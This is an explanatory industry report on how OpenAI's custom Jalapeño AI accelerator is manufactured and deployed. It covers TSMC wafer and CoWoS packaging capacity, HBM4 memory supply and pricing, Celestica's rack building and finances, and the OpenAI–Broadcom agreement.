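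TSMC starts from customers' forecasts but checks them against its own estimate of the whole market. Each company hopes to win a large part of the AI market, and they can't all succeed. Wei joked in July that every customer tells the truth about its needs, but that all these truths added together are not the truth. TSMC also works with customers to balance the supply of central processors, GPUs and XPUs, since a data center needs a mixture of chips.

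TSMC also checks whether customers can use the chips. Wei said in July that the company tracks the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers so that its chips don't end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States, and Wei called the findings good so far. These checks could affect Jalapeño even though OpenAI probably doesn't order the wafers itself. If the data centers meant for the chip fell behind schedule, TSMC would have a reason to give Broadcom's wafers to another customer.

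Nvidia and Apple have the largest claims on TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). The same sources said that Annapurna, Amazon's chip design subsidiary, had recently received more 3 nm capacity because Amazon was having more AI chips made. TSMC therefore adjusts its allocations during a shortage, and a custom chip program can benefit.

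Broadcom's share of TSMC's 3 nm wafers is not public. Because Broadcom designs accelerators for several companies, it may be able to use capacity reserved for one customer's late chip to make another chip on the same process. But when every program is on schedule, Jalapeño competes with Google's TPU and other chips for Broadcom's allocation, in addition to Broadcom's competition with TSMC's other customers.

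A sign of this tension appeared before the chip existed. In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip* relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI wanted more computing power than Broadcom could deliver, and wanted it sooner. A launch planned for the second quarter of 2026 had reportedly slipped to the third quarter at the earliest. The article identified packaging and memory as the likely obstacles ahead, and did not attribute the delay to a wafer shortage.

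### Which factory makes Jalapeño

None of the companies has named the plant. TSMC's main 3 nm site is Fab 18 in the Southern Taiwan Science Park in Tainan, where the process entered volume production at the end of 2022. The other sites TSMC has announced for 3 nm are not yet in production.

| 3 nm site | State in October 2026 | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, Tainan | Operating | Late 2022 |
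| New fab, Southern Taiwan Science Park | Under construction | First half of 2027 |
| Second fab, Arizona | Installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Further new fab, Tainan | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab, Kumamoto, Japan | In preparation | 2028 |

If Jalapeño uses a 3 nm process, its first wafers almost certainly come from Tainan, as do most or all of the chips OpenAI can receive in 2027. The Arizona fab is slightly ahead of schedule, but a wafer that enters it in the third quarter of 2027 will come out near the end of the year and still need packaging.

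TSMC could make Jalapeño or its successors in Arizona from 2028, but it has not said which customers will use the 3 nm plant there. American production would cost TSMC more, and Huang expects new overseas fabs to reduce the company's gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years. According to Evertiq, neither TSMC nor the city government has disclosed the capacity of the latest Tainan fab.

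## How the chip is packaged with its memory

After a compute die passes its wafer test, it must be mounted within millimeters of the memory that will hold the model's weights.

### Why the memory has to be so close

The faster a chip can fetch weights, the faster it can generate a reply. HBM is fast mainly because it uses many wires. Each HBM4 stack exchanges data with the processor over 2,048 wires at once, so six stacks need 12,288, plus more for addresses, clocks and power. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many wires around one chip. Wiring on silicon is much finer, but it works well only over short distances.

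A longer wire also takes more energy to carry each bit. Jalapeño can move 15.4 terabytes, or about 123 trillion bits, per second. At that rate, each extra picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit would add 123 watts of power use, more than a sixth of the chip's 700-watt rating.

Jalapeño's compute die is already about as large as a lithography scanner can print, which limits how much memory it can hold. More memory on the die could avoid the need to move data from separate memory chips, but memory built into a processor takes up much more silicon per bit than DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers.

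### How the parts come together

The memory maker first grinds DRAM dies very thin and stacks them on a base die. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias carry data down through the stack to the base die.

TSMC's packaging method is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". In the chip-on-wafer step, machines place the compute die and the memory stacks on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring, while many interposers are still part of one wafer. Microscopic solder bumps connect the parts, and resin fills the gaps. After cutting the wafer, the packager mounts each interposer on a substrate, a small, stiff circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server board. The finished package then goes to final test, where the processor runs with its own memory for the first time, at full speed and full heat.

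In ServeTheHome's slide-by-slide report, OpenAI's Hot Chips talk covered the memory but not the packaging method or who does the packaging. The best evidence that the chip uses the CoWoS packaging process is from SemiAnalysis, which says "the CoWoS design" taped out in November 2025. A 2025 press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki had also predicted CoWoS. Since CoWoS is TSMC's process, TSMC probably packages the chip as well as making the die. TSMC offers CoWoS with either a solid silicon interposer or small silicon bridges set in resin, and nobody has reported which one Jalapeño uses.

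### Six stacks of HBM4

Tom's Hardware counted six memory stacks in the launch photograph, two months before OpenAI published the memory's size and speed. Dividing OpenAI's totals by six gives 36 gibibytes and about 2.6 terabytes per second for each stack.

Both results fit a standard HBM4 product. Twelve layers of 24-gigabit DRAM make 36 gibibytes. If each of the 2,048 wires carries 10 gigabits per second, a stack delivers 2.56 terabytes per second and six deliver 15.36, which rounds to OpenAI's 15.4. SemiAnalysis also arrives at 10 gigabits per second, and the March press report about Samsung's supply specified 12-layer stacks. The configuration of each stack is an inference, but few others would match these figures.

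Jalapeño needs HBM4 that runs at 10 gigabits per second. The HBM4 standard calls for 8, and SemiAnalysis puts Nvidia's Rubin at 9.6. A stack that meets the standard could therefore still be too slow for Jalapeño.

The chip's internal layout makes it sensitive to weak memory. Jalapeño has 64 groups of computing cores, called core slices, and OpenAI gave each its own slice of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware. Dividing the chip's total memory and bandwidth by 64 gives each core slice about 3.4 gibibytes and 240 gigabytes per second. HBM4 splits a stack into 32 independent channels, so six stacks have 192, or three for each core slice. The bandwidth is also consistent with that division, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

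This arrangement lets each core slice keep its share of the weights and the KV cache (the stored intermediate results for the text so far) close by. TechInsights considers this simpler and more predictable than a conventional memory system. But a core slice with slow memory finishes late, and the other 63 may have to wait for it before they can combine their results.

OpenAI is trying to use more of the memory bandwidth it already has. In principle, 128 chips could read a trillion-parameter model more than 2,000 times a second, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI acknowledged at Hot Chips that real systems generate text much more slowly than their bandwidth allows, partly because data takes too long to move within the chip.

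### What one bad stack costs

Replacing a memory stack is rarely practical once the packager has bonded it to the interposer, so one faulty stack can force the packager to scrap five good ones, along with the compute die and the input/output die.

The risk of a faulty package grows with the number of parts. If each stack has a probability p of working after assembly, all six work with probability p⁶. At 99% per stack, 94% of packages have six good stacks. At 98% the share falls to 89%, and at 95% to 74%. Failures in the two processor dies and in assembly further reduce the share of working packages. OpenAI, Broadcom and TSMC have not published the actual share for Jalapeño.

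Losses also compound when DRAM layers are stacked. If adding each layer succeeds 99.5% of the time, 94% of 12-layer stacks are completed without a failure, compared with 96% of 8-layer stacks.

Manufacturers limit the waste by testing every part before joining it to something more expensive. Memory makers test the DRAM dies before stacking them and then test the finished stack. TSMC can check the interposer's wiring before mounting anything on it, to avoid wasting memory on a faulty interposer. The HBM design also includes spare connections that can replace broken ones.

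Some packages still turn out faulty, because tests on a bare die can't reproduce the heat of a package under full load and bonding can damage working parts. The chip lets OpenAI switch off bad memory channels, which may save some of these packages. Each channel holds about 1.1 gibibytes, so a chip with one switched off would have slightly less than the published 216. A company selling accelerators might have to market such a chip as a lesser model, but OpenAI, as its own customer, could use it if its software can handle the uneven memory.

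### Who sells HBM4, and how far ahead

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the HBM market, and all three are increasing HBM4 production. SK hynix expects HBM4 to overtake the previous generation, HBM3E, in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung said on its earnings call that its HBM4 revenue more than tripled in the third quarter and reached about 60% of its HBM sales (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

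SK hynix told investors on 28 October that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Signed long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, but the "sold out" claim also counts orders still under negotiation. For HBM in 2027, however, SK hynix has finished negotiating both volumes and prices (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

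Samsung said a day later that it had sold all its 2027 HBM at the prices it wanted and that customers kept asking for more. Micron had agreements for most of its 2027 HBM by the end of September, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026). Memory makers benefit when buyers fear a shortage, but the market research firm TrendForce also expects HBM to stay in short supply through 2027.

New HBM supply is slow to arrive because making it uses so much factory capacity. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). Samsung expects its next two generations of HBM to use even more capacity because their dies are larger and need more layers of metal wiring.

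Jalapeño's memory supply for 2027 depends largely on how much OpenAI or Broadcom had reserved before the memory makers sold out. A reservation would protect planned production, but making more chips than planned would mean competing for any extra memory the makers can supply.

### What OpenAI has arranged with Samsung and SK hynix

Samsung is the likely supplier of Jalapeño's memory, an assessment SemiAnalysis shares. The most specific claim comes from the Korea Economic Daily, whose unnamed industry sources said in March that Samsung would supply OpenAI with up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 in the second half of 2026. Samsung declined to comment, according to Reuters' summary, *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project*.

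That quantity is surprisingly large. Each Jalapeño package holds 1,728 gigabits, so 800 million gigabits would supply about 460,000 chips, but SemiAnalysis expects production to increase only gradually during 2027. The figure may be a ceiling Samsung never expected to reach, or it may include memory bought ahead for 2027. The plan may also have changed since March.

The evidence doesn't confirm that OpenAI has a direct supply contract for memory. Converge Digest, a trade site, wrote that OpenAI had signed multi-year supply agreements with Samsung for HBM4 and with SK hynix for DRAM. But Reuters describes the Samsung document as a letter of intent, as does 张 (2026), in *OpenAI自研AI芯片再进一步！与三星合作扩大，或从HBM延伸至晶圆代工*. A letter of intent sets out a plan and normally doesn't oblige either side to buy or deliver.

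Samsung signed the letter in October 2025, when it joined Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, as a memory partner. At the time, Samsung estimated that OpenAI's demand could eventually reach 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. That estimate was for the whole program, so it doesn't show how much HBM4 Samsung has set aside for Jalapeño. In September 2026, Samsung said it could not confirm information about customers.

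OpenAI is still working on its memory supply. *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met executives of Samsung and SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, in South Korea on 31 October. Samsung had announced two days earlier that its 2027 HBM was sold out.

### What the memory costs

The trade press quotes HBM prices per gigabit. In July 2026 industry sources put HBM4 at about $2 for the second half of the year and expected $4 to $5 or more in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *AI热潮推动下 行业人士：HBM4价格明年或翻倍* (2026), which relays a DigiTimes report. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is $3 to $5.50, as EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported in November. Applied to Jalapeño's inferred configuration, these prices give:

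| HBM4 price per gigabit | One 36 GB stack | Six stacks |
|---|---|---|
| $2 (late 2026) | $580 | $3,500 |
| $3 (2027, low forecast) | $860 | $5,200 |
| $4 (2027) | $1,150 | $6,900 |
| $5.50 (2027, high forecast) | $1,580 | $9,500 |

These are market prices, and whoever buys Jalapeño's memory may have negotiated different ones. A separate estimate from the Korea Economic Daily falls within the same range, with a 36 GB stack rising from $600 to $1,300, according to Hart (2026) in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*. Hart also applies a 121% increase to HBM4 contracts, but TrendForce forecast an increase of that size for the average price of all HBM. That average is rising partly because buyers are moving to HBM4, which costs more than older generations.

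A stack failure costs more at the 2027 prices. With stacks at $1,300 each, one bad stack could waste $6,500 worth of good memory in the same package.

In response, GPU and custom chip makers are considering stacks of eight layers instead of 12, according to TrendForce's analysis, reported by 박 (2026) in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. An eight-layer stack costs 10–20% more per gigabit, because the cost of its base die is spread over less memory, but the whole stack would still cost 20–27% less. Memory makers could also fill more packages from the same supply of DRAM.

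There is no report that OpenAI plans to do this. If it did so with the same 24-gigabit dies, each Jalapeño would have 144 gibibytes of memory. The number of wires would stay the same, so the bandwidth need not fall. A trillion-parameter model would need at least four chips instead of three just to hold its weights. OpenAI already spreads such models over more chips than that for speed, so losing room for the KV cache would matter more. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of users.

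### Packaging capacity and the alternatives to TSMC

CoWoS was already a bottleneck in September 2025, when Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia and AMD held much of the near-term capacity. Chen's supply-chain sources still described capacity as tight in 2026. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers or Broadcom's share of it, so nobody outside the companies can say how many Jalapeño packages Broadcom can get.

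By a rough calculation, each wafer of compute dies would need nearly two wafers of that packaging capacity. Three memory stacks side by side measure 32.9 mm, almost exactly the height Tom's Hardware estimated for the compute die, so there are probably three on each side. The die and its memory would then cover about 47 by 33 mm. Allowing another 10 mm for the input/output die, plus small gaps, gives an interposer of about 2,100 square millimeters. About 24 of these fit on a 300 mm wafer, while a 3 nm wafer would provide 43 usable compute dies at the illustrative yield for a mature process.

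Other companies can do some of this work. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, both large packaging contractors, can mount finished interposers on substrates and offer packaging methods similar to CoWoS. Intel's EMIB method replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate. Samsung also offers advanced packaging, and 张 relays speculation that Samsung could package OpenAI's later chips. None of these companies has a reported role in packaging Jalapeño. Switching Jalapeño to a different method would require a new package design and another round of testing.

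OpenAI has at least considered other designs. Mujtaba's *OpenAI Patent Reveals Custom AI Chip With 20 HBM Stacks* describes an OpenAI patent in which embedded bridges similar to Intel's join several compute dies and up to 20 HBM stacks. The bridges could connect a processor to memory that isn't directly beside it. If Jalapeño's stacks are arranged three to a side, they already fill both long edges of the die, so a successor with more memory would need either a longer edge or a way to connect to stacks farther away.

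## How Celestica builds the boards and racks

A packaged Jalapeño chip needs a circuit board, electricity, cooling, a host processor and a network before OpenAI can run a model on it. Celestica, a contract manufacturer based in Toronto, builds these into finished racks. The company began in 1994 as a spin-off from IBM's manufacturing services division and has plants in the Americas, Europe and Asia, according to MarketBeat (2025). Most of its revenue now comes from data center equipment, mainly network switches, AI servers and storage.

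### A manufacturer that also designs

Some contract manufacturers only build to the customer's design. The customer supplies complete drawings and a parts list, and the manufacturer buys the parts, assembles them and tests the result. Customers can move this work to a rival fairly easily, which keeps the manufacturer's profits low.

Other manufacturers design the product themselves from the customer's requirements. Their engineers decide how thousands of fast signals cross a circuit board, how heat leaves it and how a technician will replace a failed part. The customer needs fewer hardware engineers but has a harder time switching suppliers, because the manufacturer's staff know the design best.

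Celestica designs hardware as well as manufacturing it. Its design-led business, Hardware Platform Solutions, brought in $1.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 41% of the company's revenue, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Celestica Inc Earnings Call* (2026). AMD, for example, has hired Celestica to develop, design and manufacture the switches for its Helios AI rack.

Celestica has done at least some design work on Jalapeño. OpenAI credits it with "board, rack, and system expertise", and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI designed the system with Celestica. Neither specifies who designed which board. Nobody has reported a second manufacturer for the racks, so a delay at Celestica would probably delay the whole program.

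### Two racks for 128 chips

At Hot Chips, OpenAI presented Jalapeño as two racks side by side. One holds the accelerators, and the other holds the host processors, which are ordinary server CPUs that load the models, prepare the work and communicate with the rest of the data center.

SemiAnalysis gives the most detailed description of the racks. The accelerator rack contains eight switch trays and 16 accelerator trays, which are flat metal drawers that slide in from the front and hold eight Jalapeño chips each. The host rack has 16 trays, one for each accelerator tray. OpenAI named the trays after curry dishes, with "Vindaloo" for the accelerators, "Katsu" for the hosts and "Chana" for the switches.

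Each host tray has two AMD EPYC "Turin" processors. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC 'Turin' CPUs as hosts*, reports that OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, called this choice "pragmatic". Ho considered Nvidia's competing Vera processor a little less mature as a standalone product. With an established host processor, engineers have one fewer new part to debug while bringing up a new accelerator.

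Eight copper cables run across the front of the racks from each host tray to its accelerator tray, 128 in total. They use PCI Express, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. Other designers put the host beside the accelerators. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building A Production-Ready Optically Connected Rack For AI Scale-Up* describes a custom-chip rack in which each tray combines two accelerators with one CPU. Separate racks leave more room for accelerators close to the switches, and OpenAI could later replace the hosts without rebuilding the accelerator rack. But Celestica has to build, match and connect two racks instead of one.

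| Part | One rack pair | Full system of 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño chips | 128 | 2,048 |
| Host processors | 32 | 512 |
| Ordinary memory in the hosts | 24 terabytes | 384 terabytes |
| Switch chips for the local domain | 6 | 96 |
| Switch chips for links between racks | 4 (estimated) | 64 (estimated) |
| Copper wire pairs behind the trays | 8,192 | 131,072 |

The hosts also add to the demand for memory. SemiAnalysis reports that each host has 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, or 24 terabytes for each pair of racks, while the pair's 128 accelerators hold about 30 terabytes of HBM4, a high-bandwidth memory. Both types are in short supply.

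### From a package to a tray

Celestica's work on a tray starts with a bare circuit board. A board for AI accelerators typically has 20 or more layers of copper wiring, because it must carry very fast signals and very large currents without letting them interfere. A machine prints solder paste onto the board, other machines place the small components, and an oven melts the solder. Large packages are the hardest to attach because they can warp slightly in the oven and leave some of the thousands of connections on their underside open. Technicians therefore X-ray the hidden joints.

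Voltage regulators sit next to each package. A modern processor runs at less than one volt, so it needs a large current to get enough power. A 700-watt chip at 0.8 volts, for example, would draw 875 amperes, several times what a typical house can take from the grid. The power lost in copper rises with the square of the current, so designers deliver electricity at a higher voltage and lower it only a few centimeters from the chip.

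Higher voltage also reduces the current needed to power the whole rack. Many AI racks distribute power at 48 volts, at which 130 kilowatts would require about 2,700 amperes and thick copper bars. At 800 volts, the current would be about 160 amperes. Semiconductor Engineering's example uses high-voltage direct current for this reason. OpenAI has not disclosed which voltage Jalapeño's racks use.

Workers then attach the cooling hardware and connectors and test the tray by itself. The industry calls this stage L10, meaning the tray is complete, tested, and ready to go into a rack. A fault missed here could later hold up a rack of 128 accelerators. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has invested in redundancy at the tray level, though it does not describe the spare parts or how they take over.

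### The network inside a rack

Each Jalapeño chip has 32 network lanes, 24 of which serve the local domain. Those 24 lanes each carry 200 gigabits per second in each direction, for a total of 4,800 gigabits per second each way, or the 600 gigabytes per second that OpenAI publishes.

These lanes lead to six Broadcom Tomahawk 6 switch chips, each of which can handle 102.4 terabits per second, or 512 lanes. If each accelerator's 24 lanes are divided evenly, four go to each switch, so 128 accelerators use all 512 lanes on every switch.

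As a result, data can travel between any two chips in the rack through just one switch. If one of the six switches failed, every accelerator could still reach all the others, but at up to 500 gigabytes per second instead of 600.

The wiring runs through a backplane, a set of copper cables at the back of the rack that the trays plug into. Nvidia's large racks have a similar one. Each lane needs one pair of wires to send and another to receive, so 128 chips with 32 lanes each need 8,192 pairs. Copper cables need no power and cost less than optical links, but at these speeds they work over only a couple of meters. This is a strong reason to pack 128 accelerators into a single rack.

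### The network between racks

The remaining eight lanes on each chip form a second network, which connects 16 racks at a third of the local speed. Data going to another rack passes through a switch in its own rack, travels over optical fiber and passes through a second switch at the other end.

SemiAnalysis believes that each rack has four Tomahawk 6 switch chips for connecting to other racks, two in each of two trays. The rack's bandwidth supports this estimate. Its 128 accelerators can send 204.8 terabits per second toward other racks, which would fill half the capacity of four chips and leave the other half for the fibers leaving the rack. The rack needs 128 optical modules, one per accelerator, because each module carries 1.6 terabits per second.

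The fibers probably also pass through optical circuit switches, according to SemiAnalysis. These switches redirect light, often with tiny mirrors, without converting it into an electrical signal. They can't sort individual packets of data as a Tomahawk can, but they use little power and let an operator change which racks connect to each other without moving cables.

OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips that the two network levels have different speeds because inference produces different kinds of traffic, according to ServeTheHome. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic for one layer of the model and have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. This happens many times for each word, so it needs the fast local network. Expert parallelism generates less demanding traffic. Many large models contain specialized blocks called experts and use only a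 few of them for each piece of text, so OpenAI can place the experts on different chips and send data only to the ones it needs.

Few current models need 2,048 chips. SemiAnalysis thinks the larger network is preparation for models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters or for prompts of 2 to 4 million tokens (words or word fragments). At four bits per parameter, even 20 trillion parameters would take up only 10 terabytes, about a third of the HBM4 in one rack, so the additional racks would mainly add speed and hold the KV caches of many long conversations. The option is fairly cheap, since SemiAnalysis estimates that both levels of the network together account for only about 10% of the system's cost.

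Celestica has relevant experience with this part of the system. It told investors in July that it would start mass-producing its first 1.6-terabit switches in the third quarter. A Tomahawk 6 provides 64 ports at that speed. OpenAI has not named Celestica as the maker of the Chana trays, but Celestica's responsibility for boards, racks and systems suggests that it builds them.

### How much power a rack draws

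SemiAnalysis puts the accelerator rack at 130 kilowatts, about 40 kilowatts more than the combined rating of its 128 accelerators. Switches, optical modules, other electronics and power conversion losses account for the difference. SemiAnalysis expects the host rack to draw 31 kilowatts in production, but data centers have to reserve about 50 kilowatts for it.

| Load | One rack pair | Full system of 16 pairs |
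|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at the 550 watts OpenAI measured | 70 kW | 1.1 MW |
| Accelerators at their rated 700 watts | 90 kW | 1.4 MW |
| Complete accelerator rack | 130 kW | 2.1 MW |
| Both racks, expected in production | 161 kW | 2.6 MW |
| Both racks, with the full host reserve | 180 kW | 2.9 MW |

The accelerators' rated power is therefore little more than half of what the system draws. The system draws 161 kilowatts, or about 1.26 kilowatts for each of its 128 chips. One gigawatt could supply roughly 6,200 rack pairs, or about 800,000 chips, if all of it reached the racks. If cooling and other building equipment added 20% to the load, it could supply about 660,000 chips.

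These estimates may be slightly high. OpenAI measured 550 watts or less per chip, which would reduce each rack's draw by at least 19 kilowatts. But a data center operator can't plan for the lower figure unless it is confident that no future model will make the chips draw more power, or has software that can limit their power.

### Getting the heat out

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. A cooling system has to remove 130 kilowatts of heat, about as much as 65 two-kilowatt room heaters produce, from a cabinet that takes up roughly a square meter of floor.

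Air is a poor coolant for a rack that gives off 130 kilowatts of heat. To carry that heat away while warming by 15°C, air would have to flow through the rack at about 7 cubic meters per second, fast enough to replace all the air in a small bedroom every four seconds. Water warming by the same amount would only have to flow at about 2 liters per second.

Neither OpenAI nor SemiAnalysis has described how Jalapeño is cooled, but the layout strongly suggests liquid cooling. A full-height rack has around 48 slots, each about 4.4 centimeters high, and this one holds 24 trays, so each tray can be at most two slots high. The eight accelerators in each tray together produce up to 5.6 kilowatts of heat, and a tray of that height has too little space for the large metal heat sinks and fans that air cooling would require.

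In the most common form of liquid cooling, a metal block called a cold plate sits on top of each processor, and liquid flows through narrow channels inside it. Hoses take the warm liquid to a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to the building's water system. Semiconductor Engineering describes a custom-chip rack in which workers install the cold plates during tray assembly.

Liquid cooling makes manufacturing harder because a leak can destroy expensive electronics. A Hot Chips (2025) presentation on Meta's AI racks described leak sensors at key components and at the tray, rack and floor levels. A controller in each rack responds according to the leak's location and severity. Celestica would need a similar system for Jalapeño and would have to test every connection before shipping.

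Data centers designed for air-cooled servers may also need new pipes and pumps before they can accept the racks. Some operators, including Meta, instead use a unit that cools the liquid with fans, but these units take up floor space and still release the heat into the room.

### Assembling and testing the rack

Workers first install the power equipment, coolant pipes and copper backplane in the empty frame. They then slide in the trays, which plug into all three. Tolerances are tight because each tray has to make hundreds of electrical connections and its coolant connections at the same time.

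Finding bad network connections takes much of the testing effort. A rack has 4,096 lanes between the accelerators and switches. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, about a third of racks would have at least one bad lane. A damaged connector may also work at first but produce errors when it gets hot, so technicians have to test the rack under load.

Technicians check the rack for leaks and turn on the power in stages. The rack then runs demanding workloads for hours or days, a process called burn-in, to expose weak parts that would otherwise fail soon after delivery. They replace any parts that fail and repeat the tests.

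Celestica therefore needs a lot of electricity and cooling in its own factories. If it built a gigawatt's worth of racks in a year and tested each pair for three days, it would finish about 17 pairs a day and have about 50 under test at any time. Those 50 pairs would draw more than 8 megawatts. This helps explain why Celestica included better power supplies in its factory investment plans for 2026.

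The last test covers several racks connected by fiber and usually takes place in the data center. OpenAI is working to shorten the time between a rack's arrival at the loading dock and its installation, according to SemiAnalysis. Doing more of the work at the factory reduces the work at the data center, as long as nothing comes loose during shipping.

### How fast Celestica is growing

Evertiq's *Celestica expects revenue to almost double to $40 billion in 2027* (2026) reports that Celestica's revenue rose 83% to $5.83 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue from the segment that contains networking, servers and storage more than doubled, to $4.87 billion. The rest came from businesses such as aerospace, industrial equipment and health technology.

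Celestica expects revenue of $21 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, more than three times its 2025 revenue. At an investor day on 27 October 2026, it said that customers' 2028 forecasts for programs it had already won were "meaningfully higher" than its 2027 outlook (Hsiao, 2026, *Celestica says awarded programs already put 2028 demand above its 2027 outlook*). Customers can cut forecasts more easily than firm orders, so the 2028 demand is less certain than it would be if they had already placed orders.

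Celestica's revenue includes the cost of parts, so it overstates how much of the work the company does itself. Its adjusted gross margin in the second quarter was 11.5%, which means parts, labor and other production costs took up about 88.5% of revenue.

Growing this fast takes a lot of cash because Celestica has to buy many parts before it can deliver a rack. Its inventory reached $3.4 billion at the end of June, $1.5 billion more than a year earlier. In the third quarter it raised $3.45 billion by selling shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Celestica Q3 2026* (2026), which links the sale to the cost of expansion. The money makes Celestica less likely to turn down work for lack of funds. A shortage of parts is harder to fix, and Celestica told investors in July that it had allowed for limited component supplies and uncertain start dates for new programs in its 2026 outlook.

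### How much of the growth is Jalapeño

Very little of Celestica's revenue in 2026 can come from Jalapeño. OpenAI expects to have only a limited number of systems in place this year, according to Axios. Celestica attributed its second-quarter growth mainly to 800-gigabit switches and an AI computing program for a hyperscaler, a company that operates very large data centers. During that quarter, Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples.

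Three customers provided 32%, 17% and 14% of Celestica's second-quarter revenue, or about $3 billion in total. Celestica did not name them on its July call, but OpenAI is unlikely to have been one of them, since even the smallest share was worth over $650 million.

Relying on a few customers makes Celestica's revenue volatile. Its revenue from servers and storage fell 24% in the third quarter of 2025 because one hyperscaler was changing to a new generation of AI hardware, according to AllMind's *CLS Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). That revenue rose 167% in the second quarter of 2026. Celestica's large customers also compete with OpenAI for its engineers, factory space and test equipment. OpenAI starts as a small customer, but the size of its plans gives Celestica a reason to treat it well.

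Jalapeño should contribute more in 2027. Celestica told investors in July, without naming the customers, that it was preparing several significant new programs to launch in the second half of 2026 and into 2027, according to AllMind. Jalapeño may be one of them, though most of its 2027 output is scheduled for the end of the year, according to SemiAnalysis.

Several customers are contributing to the $19 billion that Celestica expects to add in 2027. Celestica's chief executive, Rob Mionis, attributed the demand to "leading hyperscalers and frontier AI labs", so crediting Jalapeño with most of the increase would be a mistake.

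SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, which would be about 620 rack pairs. The price of a pair is not public, and how much Celestica receives for each one depends heavily on whether it buys the accelerators or only installs them. As a rough estimate, if Celestica received $1 million to $3 million per pair, 100 megawatts would bring in $0.6 billion to $1.9 billion, or roughly 2% to 5% of its expected 2027 revenue. Jalapeño would have to reach several hundred megawatts in 2027 to become one of Celestica's largest programs.

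### Where Celestica is adding capacity

Celestica planned to spend about $1 billion on expansion in 2026 and to bring the new capacity online during 2026 and 2027, according to I-Connect007's *Celestica Announces Q4, FY 2025 Financial Results*. It is constructing several buildings at its campus in Thailand, expanding around Dallas and Fort Worth in Texas, and investing in its plants in Mexico and Japan. It is also adding design centers in Asia and the United States.

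Celestica invested $264 million in the second quarter of 2026, or 5.6% of revenue, up from 1.1% a year earlier. It plans to spend another $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 2027. I-Connect007 reported that in May Celestica gave an update on its plans for AllianceTexas, a large industrial development in Fort Worth.

Celestica has not publicly assigned any of these sites to Jalapeño. It described some of its American investments as customer-driven, which could equally refer to OpenAI or to one of Celestica's larger customers. The new factories make the expected increase in late 2027 more plausible, because much of the added capacity should be running by then.

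### The route from Taiwan to the data center

Jalapeño's compute dies almost certainly come from Tainan, and TSMC probably packages them in Taiwan with memory from South Korea. The packages then go to a Celestica plant, almost certainly by air because they are small, light and very valuable. A year's supply for a gigawatt would be around 800,000 packages, which cargo planes could carry easily.

From there, the route depends on where Celestica does each job, which it has not disclosed. It could build complete racks in Thailand and ship them across the Pacific, or make the trays in Asia and assemble the racks in Texas or Mexico, close to American data centers. A finished AI rack can weigh well over a ton and needs protection from shocks, so shipping trays to a rack plant near the data center is often cheaper and safer. Celestica is expanding in both Thailand and Texas, which would fit the second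 route but also separate programs for different customers.

Sea freight from Southeast Asia to the United States takes several weeks, while air freight takes a few days. For racks that OpenAI wants to use immediately, the delay could cost more than the air freight, because expensive chips would sit idle at sea.

Tariffs also affect the choice of route, because the same accelerator can face different rates depending on whether it enters the United States as a chip, in a tray or in a complete rack. The rate depends on the type of product and its country of origin, which is not necessarily the country it was shipped from. Customs officials generally treat the last country where the product underwent a substantial transformation as its origin. A server built in Thailand around Taiwanese chips might therefore count as Thai, even though the chips might count as Taiwanese if they arrived separately.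 Bolting finished trays into a frame may not be enough to change their origin.

If a pair of racks costs $3 million, every 10 percentage points of tariff on their full value would add $300,000.

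## Who orders, pays for and owns the hardware

Filling data centers with these racks will cost many billions of dollars, and OpenAI has said little about who will pay. The main public commitment is an agreement that OpenAI and Broadcom announced on 13 October 2025 for 10 gigawatts of accelerators, measured by the electricity they draw. RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* compares this with the electricity needs of more than 8 million American households.

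### What the companies agreed in October 2025

Under the agreement, OpenAI designs the accelerators and the systems around them, and Broadcom helps develop and deploy them. Broadcom was to start deploying racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.

According to Broadcom (2025), OpenAI and Broadcom already had "long-standing agreements" to develop the accelerators together and for Broadcom to supply them, but they had signed only a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet outlines a deal's main points and usually doesn't oblige either side to complete it. MoFo (2025), the law firm that advised OpenAI, described the start of deployment as a target.

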